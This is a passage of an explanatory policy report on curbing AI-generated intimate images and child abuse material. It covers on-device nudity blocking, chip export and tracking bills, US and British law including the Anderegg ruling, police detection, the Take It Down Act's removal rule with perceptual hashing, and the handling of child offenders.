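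Fake notes have nevertheless become rarer. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) estimates that there was at most one fake for every 40,000 genuine American notes in fiscal 2023, compared with one in 10,000 in 2005. Judson credits at least part of the fall to more secure banknotes and better public education. Among notes of $20 and below, nearly 90% of the fakes are poor copies, typically made on inkjet printers or copiers. Home equipment still produces most low-value fakes, then, but a cashier who looks at the note can usually spot one. Detection doesn't protect the victim of a fake intimate image in the same way, because spotting the fake doesn't undo the harm.

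Banknote detection was feasible because central banks design the notes and can put the same machine-readable mark in millions of them, so software only has to find that mark. A few companies made most of the printers, scanners and photo editors, so the banks could negotiate with each one. Few people have a lawful need to print a realistic $20 bill, and those who need a picture of one can get an approved version.

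Intimate images have none of these advantages. No authority can mark every human body, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Hobbyists write much of the software that generates images, and they have no reason to include a detector. Matching pictures against a database of known CSAM is closer to the banknote method because the software looks for specific images, but a newly generated picture isn't in the database.

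### Nudity detection on phones

Phone makers have built in nudity detection, which is harder than finding one fixed mark in a picture but easier than judging consent. A small classifier on the phone checks each picture, so the picture doesn't have to leave the phone, and the phone blurs or blocks what the classifier flags. The classifier can't tell whether a nude is genuine, generated or consensual, but that matters less on a child's phone, where the aim is to block all nudes.

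The British government wants to make this compulsory. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to show how they would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies' commitments were significant but fell short. Apple had already linked age checks in its operating system to a block on nude images in iMessage and FaceTime (Nandy, 2026, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*).

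The government therefore promised a new law. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out its principles. The block must cover the whole device, including the camera and other companies' apps. It must be on by default, and only an adult who has passed a reliable age check may remove it. The government has said only that it will introduce the law "as soon as possible", and that it will reconsider whether a law is necessary if the companies do the work themselves. It also plans to require nudity blocking in apps that children use.

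The plan is mainly a response to grooming and blackmail. Nandy cites the Internet Watch Foundation's estimate that children took 91% of the images themselves. A block on the camera would do nothing against nudification, because the original photograph is usually innocent. The block on viewing and sending could help much more. A 15-year-old who used a nudification site on a phone could not see the result, and classmates could not open a copy sent to them. This may be the most useful device control against fake images that spread around schools.

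It would do little about adults who generate images on a home computer. They could pass the age check on their phones. The talks have also been with Apple and Google, while a computer with an NVIDIA card normally runs Windows or Linux.

Child-safety groups back the plan, but privacy experts warn that it means scanning (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). A classifier that runs only on the phone and reports to nobody is much less intrusive than one that sends pictures to a company. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the central banks' group (CBCDG) makes the same distinction for its own system, which does not track what people do. Still, software that examines every picture on a phone could later look for other things, and a change of law could make it report what it finds. That fear helped lead Apple to abandon, in December 2022, its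 2021 plan to check photographs for known CSAM before they reached iCloud.

The age check raises a different privacy problem, because adults would have to prove their age to use their own phones freely. The classifier would also make mistakes. If, for example, it wrongly blocked one innocent picture in 1,000 and a teenager's phone handled 50 pictures a day, it would block an innocent picture, such as a beach photograph or a medical diagram, about every 20 days. That is tolerable for a holiday picture, but less so for one the teenager needs to send to a doctor.

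### American chip bills and export rules

The United States is closer than any other country to requiring controls in AI chips, though for a reason unrelated to intimate images. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips to stop smuggling to China. As drafted, it allows for checks through data centre inspections, written statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

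A signal can show roughly where a chip is because data cannot travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 km a second. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it, so it can't be in Shanghai. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem closer. This test can help locate the chip, but it doesn't show what the chip is calculating.

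NVIDIA opposes building any means of remote control into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that a hidden way into a chip, or a switch for disabling it remotely, would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, criticized the location checks as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

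The bill's sponsors say the technology already exists. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's staff agreed in private that the company could do it but "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which published the interview, asked it to confirm this. Foster's account is evidence that the checks are possible, but it doesn't answer the security objection. That objection is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a chip that only signs a reply, since someone who stole the chip's key could fake its location but couldn't use the key to shut it down.

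In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips at the level of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks, who champions the act, says the package also includes legislation from Tom Cotton, the Senate sponsor of the Chip Security Act. On the weekend of 5 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

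Export rules have already affected gaming cards. In October 2023 the US government tightened its limits on sales to China, using a score for each chip:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

At its fastest 16-bit setting, the RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations a second, which gives it a score of 5,280, above the 4,800 limit that applied to chips not meant for data centres. NVIDIA responded with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with 11% fewer processing cores and a score just under the limit. NVIDIA's current RTX 50 gaming cards also use the Blackwell design, so the performance limits in the final law will determine whether the new ban covers any of them.

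These export rules address smuggling and the military strength of rival states. They don't restrict buyers in the United States or Britain, and a buyer in China can make the same fake nude on a slower card that the rules allow, with a slightly longer wait. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on cards that score far below the limit. An export rule strict enough to prevent home image generation would have to stop the sale of ordinary gaming cards.

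### Old cards and other manufacturers

Suppose a government did find a hardware control that worked and required it in every new card. People would still have their old ones. As an illustration, assume that half the old cards stop working or go to scrap every five years:

share still in use = ½^(years since the mandate ÷ 5)

If half of the cards sold before the mandate were retired every five years, a quarter would remain in use after ten years and an eighth after 15. The share would take nearly 17 years to fall to a tenth. The real rate could be faster or slower. Reselling a card doesn't retire it, and announcing the mandate would encourage people to stock up beforehand. Old cards also stay useful for a long time. The RTX 3060, which NVIDIA restricted in 2021, can run MiniMax's 2026 video model, H3.

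NVIDIA is also not the only supplier, since AMD and Intel make gaming cards and Apple's computers can run image generators on Apple's own chips. A national law could cover every device sold in the country, as the British plan tries to do for children's phones, but it would not cover a card bought abroad or rented in a foreign data centre. A smaller model can also run on a computer's main processor without a graphics card, though more slowly.

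Any control strict enough to be effective would mostly restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Gamers would depend on the manufacturer to keep its list of approved software up to date, and a student who wrote a new kind of model would need permission to run it. Some failures could be permanent. If the manufacturer signed a faulty driver, as NVIDIA did in 2021, people could keep using it to avoid the control. If the manufacturer went out of business, its cards might not run any model released afterwards.

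## Prosecuting users and removing images after the fact

If nothing stops a person from making an abusive image at home, the law can still punish that person, and it can make platforms remove the image once someone shares it. Making, possessing, sharing and threatening to share such an image are separate acts, and a country may punish only some of them.

### Who punishes which act

Mai and colleagues compare the law of England and Wales, a single criminal jurisdiction, with US federal and state law. The table is based on their account. Its first three rows cover realistic synthetic images of children, and the rest cover fake intimate images of adults who did not consent.

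| Act | England and Wales | US federal law | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making CSAM | Offence | Offence if it shows an identifiable child or is obscene | Offence in most |
| Possessing CSAM | Offence | The same, but one appeals court protects some possession at home | Varies |
| Sharing CSAM | Offence | Offence if it shows an identifiable child or is obscene | Offence in most |
| Making an adult's image | Offence | No offence | Offence in some |
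| Possessing an adult's image | No specific offence listed | No offence | Varies |
| Sharing an adult's image | Offence | Offence | Offence, with varying definitions |
| Threatening to share it | Offence | Offence | Varies |

American courts call material obscene if it meets three conditions: an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to sexual interest; it is patently offensive; and it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury has to decide this in each case.

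The two countries' laws differ most on images of adults. A man in London who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody commits an offence under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He would break no federal law by doing this in Chicago, because the Take It Down Act of May 2025 punishes only sharing such images or threatening to.

In either country, the prosecutor must show that the image depicts a real, identifiable person. Mai and colleagues point out that existing guidance doesn't specify how close the likeness has to be. In one study they cite, software matched generated faces to real people in the training data, but human reviewers disagreed with some of the matches, and some of the matched images had no visible face. Tattoos and skin marks help identify people in photographs, but it is unclear how reliable they are in generated images.

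### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user who had apparently sent sexual images of children that looked computer-generated to a minor. In the messages, the user said he had made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and laptop. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that he installed the model on the laptop, with additions for sexual content, and used it to make hundreds of images of young children. The Justice Department had put the number in the thousands when it announced his arrest. The government concedes that the images show no actual child.

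Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16 and possessing them. A district judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 three judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal, and the other three charges remain in place.

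The judges relied on three Supreme Court decisions about the First Amendment, which protects free speech. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces their reasoning in full.

- **Stanley v. Georgia (1969).** Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. The First Amendment doesn't generally protect obscenity, but the Court held that a state can't punish somebody merely for possessing it at home.
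- **Osborne v. Ohio (1990).** Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in a man's home. The Court allowed this prosecution because Ohio was trying to protect the children in such photographs by destroying the market for them. Georgia had been trying to protect the viewer's mind.
- **Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002).** The Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. Nobody had abused a child to make them, so the reason for denying protection to real abuse images didn't apply. The ban also reached images that weren't obscene.

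Congress responded in 2003 with the law that prosecutors later used against Anderegg. Its possession provision covers obscene images of minors even if the minor doesn't exist. The precedents did not clearly cover his case, since the alleged images were obscene but had no real victim. The judges applied Stanley because that decision had depended on where the material was rather than what it showed.

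The government argued that Stanley didn't apply because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Accepting the government's argument would have left computer owners with almost nothing of the right that Stanley protects.

Prosecutors also gave four reasons for making an exception: offenders could use generated images to groom children, viewing them could make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a child in a picture is real. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. It had answered the market argument, for example, by reasoning that few producers would risk prison by abusing real children if fakes were just as good.

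The Supreme Court had left room for stronger evidence that such images lead to abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 US Sentencing Commission report, 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure comes from people convicted over child pornography, and it doesn't show that looking at images caused the aggravating conduct.

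### Doubts about the ruling

Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate one asking the Supreme Court for guidance, and Judge Joshua Kolar joined it. Lee cited Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in 2002 that the government might have a compelling reason to ban a narrow category of lawful images if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real images were real. Lee thought technology might have reached that point.

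He also suggested, though the government had not, that demand for generated material might increase demand for real material to train on, because training data has sometimes included abuse images. The child-protection group PACT makes a similar point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, and urges the Supreme Court to revisit its "dial-up-era jurisprudence".

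The training argument is weak for a finished base model, since running Stable Diffusion at home creates no need for more training pictures. It is stronger for an adapter trained on abuse images, but whoever trained that adapter had real abuse images, and Osborne already allows states to punish possessing them. The difficulty of proof is a better reason to reconsider the 2002 decision, because investigators now face a problem that was only predicted then.

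Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the Supreme Court to act. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the 2002 justices could not have imagined abuse images generated on this scale, and that their reasoning deserves another look. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) calls on the Court to clarify the law on obscenity and child pornography.

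No rehearing, Supreme Court petition or trial in the case had become public by early December 2026. The usual 90-day period for a petition ended on 23 November, but the Supreme Court can extend it by up to 60 days.

### What the ruling leaves punishable

The ruling protects less than headlines suggest, since it binds federal courts in only three states. Still, WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes it as a potential test for Texas law.

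The right to possess obscene material under *Stanley* applies only at home and doesn't include a right to receive it. In January 2026, another federal court followed the same reasoning in *United States v. Yener* but refused to dismiss the charge because police had found the defendant's phone on him at a diner and other material in a storage unit, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional.

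The ruling does not apply to nudified photographs of real children. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests, and the federal child pornography laws cover such pictures.

The production charge matters most for home users. Anyone who generates an image and keeps it has also produced it, and production carries five to 20 years in prison, more than possession usually does. A person in Wisconsin may have a constitutional right to keep an image even though making it was a serious crime. A later court will have to explain that difference or extend the protection to production. Until then, prosecutors can avoid much of the ruling's effect by charging production, if they can prove that the suspect made the image rather than downloading it.

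The same statute also faces a different challenge. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) whether the statute can apply to a hand-drawn cartoon. This would be a poor case for settling the law on realistic images, since nobody could mistake a cartoon for evidence of a real crime.

### Realistic images in British law

*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) points out that British judges have no equivalent of Stanley to apply. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. According to the law firm Holborn Adams, the law treats the person shown as a child if the overall impression is that they are one. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists. A person in England who made the images in the Anderegg indictment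 could therefore face prosecution for making and possessing them, even if the images never left the house.

British law also distinguishes less sharply between making and possessing than American law does. English courts have long treated downloading an indecent photograph as making one, because it creates a new copy, so an offender can't escape a charge of making by claiming that somebody else generated the picture.

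Which law applies depends on whether the image looks real. A separate law from 2009 covers drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images. Childlight (2025), a child-safety research institute, reports that in England and Wales it is an offence to possess or share such images, but not to make them. Someone who makes one and keeps it still commits the possession offence. Childlight also reports that Scotland punishes neither making nor possessing such images.

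Such images can be hard to grade, as the case of Hugh Nelson shows. A court in Bolton jailed him for 18 years in 2024. He had used software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold. According to the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, the results looked like cartoons and did not meet prosecutors' standard for pseudo-photographs. Newer generators will make such cases rarer. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the IWF sampled AI images from a dark-web forum in spring 2024 and found 90% realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs.

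The British rule can send a person to prison for private pictures that show no real person, which is a serious drawback. The US Supreme Court refused in 1969 to let a state control what people look at alone at home, and that principle keeps its force even when the pictures are repellent. In the rule's favour, it stops an offender with photographs of real abuse from going free by claiming that a computer made them. This argument gets stronger as the two kinds of image become harder to tell apart.

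### How police find people who generate at home

Prosecutors said Anderegg "was only caught because Instagram detected and reported" images he had sent to a 15-year-old boy on a single day, according to ABC17 News. He had allegedly made hundreds of images by then.

The American reporting system relies on companies to report abuse they find on their own servers. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that this leaves abuse involving models on home computers largely undetected. OpenAI, by contrast, sent about 80 times as many tips to the CyberTipline in one period of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier. Such an increase reflects both what people ask a monitored service to do and how closely the company checks.

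Police can find home users through their dealings with other people. In February 2025 Danish police and Europol, the EU's police agency, announced Operation Cumberland, one of the first international operations against AI-generated abuse images. The main suspect was a Danish man who allegedly made the images and ran a website where people paid a token sum for access. Investigators identified 273 suspects in connection with the site, searched 33 homes, seized 173 devices and arrested 25 people across 19 countries. Police traced the customers through the seller's records, which would not have led them to someone who made the same images but sold none.

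Investigators find other offenders while searching for something else. Yener was facing separate terrorism-related charges. In Alaska, investigators found AI-generated pictures among the 32 images and three videos belonging to a man named O'Connor, according to the Justice Department. He pleaded guilty to receiving child pornography and was sentenced to five years. Prosecutors don't need a new law for cases like his, where generated images are on the same devices as other abuse material. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up* (2025) reports that AI images are appearing in more Minnesota criminal cases. The state had received over 10,500 tips about child pornography by mid-September 2025, but that total includes material made without AI.

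Forums on hidden networks are harder to reach. In Operation Grayskull, which ended in 2025, the FBI and the Justice Department shut down four dark-web sites for abuse material. Those sites were for conventional material, but offenders could use similar ones to exchange models and training pictures.

Police therefore mainly find people who share images or attract attention in another way. A law against making these images is still useful once police have a suspect, because it lets them charge the suspect for all the images on the computer, not just the one that someone sent. It is less likely to deter a careful person who expects never to be found.

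### Telling a real child from a generated one

The CyberTipline received 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, of which just over 182,000 were actionable, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. More than half were therefore not actionable but still had to be sorted.

When investigators receive an actionable report, their most urgent task is to find out whether a child is in danger. If an image shows an unidentified child, they look for clues to who and where the child is. If the image is generated, they may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real child waits for help. Dismissing a photograph of real abuse as generated is a worse mistake. Judge Lee's opinion cites a warning that offenders may make such photographs look computer-generated. Even a genuine watermark can't rule out a real victim.

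British law makes convictions easier, but investigators still have to look for any real child in the images. In the United States, prosecutors who can't prove that a child is real can charge the image as obscene, but the jury must then also judge it against community standards. In the Seventh Circuit, an obscenity charge no longer works against someone who has realistic images at home if there is no evidence that they made, received or shared them. This exception is narrow, but it may cover someone who generated images on a home computer and then deleted the prompts and the software.

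### The 48-hour rule and image matching

Prosecution can take years, and victims usually want the picture removed immediately. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The request must identify the picture, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and include a signature and contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

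The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule and can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, with a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or miss, so outsiders can't easily check compliance.

Platforms find copies of an image by comparing hashes. An ordinary hash matches only identical files, so cropping the picture defeats it. A perceptual hash is a code that similar pictures share. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hashing system for abuse images, tolerates resizing and light filters.

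In a simplified version, the software shrinks a picture to eight squares and measures the brightness of each from 0 to 255. It then writes 1 for every square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the rest.

| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Code | Digits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 90, 70, 50 | 110 | 11001000 | – |
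| Brightened copy | 220, 200, 80, 60, 210, 110, 90, 70 | 130 | 11001000 | 0 |
| Retouched copy | 195, 170, 65, 45, 185, 120, 75, 55 | 113.75 | 11001100 | 1 |
| New picture | 50, 60, 190, 200, 70, 180, 60, 90 | 112.5 | 00110100 | 6 |

If the platform allows one digit to differ in a match, it catches both copies and ignores the new picture. Real systems use much longer codes. Meta's PDQ, for example, uses 256 digits, and platforms commonly accept up to 31 differences. A looser limit catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

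The last row also shows why matching does little against newly generated images. The new picture might show the same woman in the same room, but its code won't resemble any on the list until somebody reports the picture. A person with a model at home can make another in seconds, and the victim has to find each one and request its removal. The Act's phrase "identical copies" may not cover the retouched version.

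Prosecution and removal work least well when there are very many images. Grok's users generated an estimated three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, in 11 days around New Year 2026. Thirty-five state attorneys general asked xAI to delete the images Grok had made and suspend the users responsible. At that scale, asking the company to delete images is more realistic than expecting every woman shown to make a separate request.

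### Wrongful removal and private messages

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups object that people will use the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves a picture up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so the cautious choice is to delete without checking. A politician could report an embarrassing but genuine news photograph, or a business a critic's post. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

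This objection is persuasive because the Take It Down Act lacks two protections that American copyright law has had since 1998. Under copyright law, someone who reports an infringement can be liable for knowingly misrepresenting the facts, and the person who posted the material can contest its removal. Congress could add both protections to the Act. A genuine victim would lose nothing, because the picture could stay offline during the dispute.

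A second objection is that the Act exempts email but not messaging services in general. Critics fear that companies will scan everyone's private messages, or abandon end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading what its users send. This fear seems somewhat overstated for the removal rule itself, because the process starts with a request, and a recipient can report a message without any scanning. A company that can't read its users' messages can also argue that searching them for copies isn't a reasonable effort.

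Privacy makes prosecution harder, though. Anderegg allegedly sent his images to a 15-year-old by direct message, and the case exists because Instagram could see them. If he had used an encrypted service, the police would probably have depended on the recipient to report him.

### Offenders who are children

Many offenders are under 18 and target their classmates. In a lawsuit filed in New Jersey in late 2025, a 16-year-old girl alleges that classmates copied photographs of her at 14 from her Instagram account and used the app ClothOff to make fake nude images of her. She is suing the app's developer and says she can't find out how far the fake images spread.

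A law written for adult sex offenders is poorly suited to cases where the accused is a child. In England and Wales, where criminal responsibility starts at ten, a 14-year-old boy who makes a realistic nude of a girl in his class commits the same offence as a man who makes such images for sale. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from a youth-justice organisation, warns that the blurred line between synthetic and real abuse images creates new legal risks for accused children.

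Police in England and Wales can avoid prosecuting someone by recording that a crime took place but that formal action is not in the public interest. This option, known as Outcome 21, dates from 2016 and was meant largely for teenagers who share nude pictures of themselves or each other. It is better suited to a boy who made one picture, deleted it and apologised than to one who used pictures to threaten a girl for months.

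A court can also convict without imposing custody. In 2024 a youth court in the Spanish city of Badajoz convicted 15 minors over fake nudes of girls in the town of Almendralejo. It gave them a year's probation, with classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

Nobody yet has good evidence on which response best prevents a repeat of this offence. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (2010), by Anthony Petrosino and colleagues, reviewed 29 controlled trials involving young offenders in general. It found that taking them through the courts did not reduce later offending, and on average seemed to increase it, compared with releasing them or diverting them to other programmes. Most of those trials were decades old and concerned offences such as theft, so they are only a rough guide.

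The interests of the girl in the picture also matter. If the school does nothing and she has to sit beside the boy who made it, diversion will look to her like indifference. Even without a criminal conviction, a school can move him to another class, make him hand over every copy and tell her what it has done.
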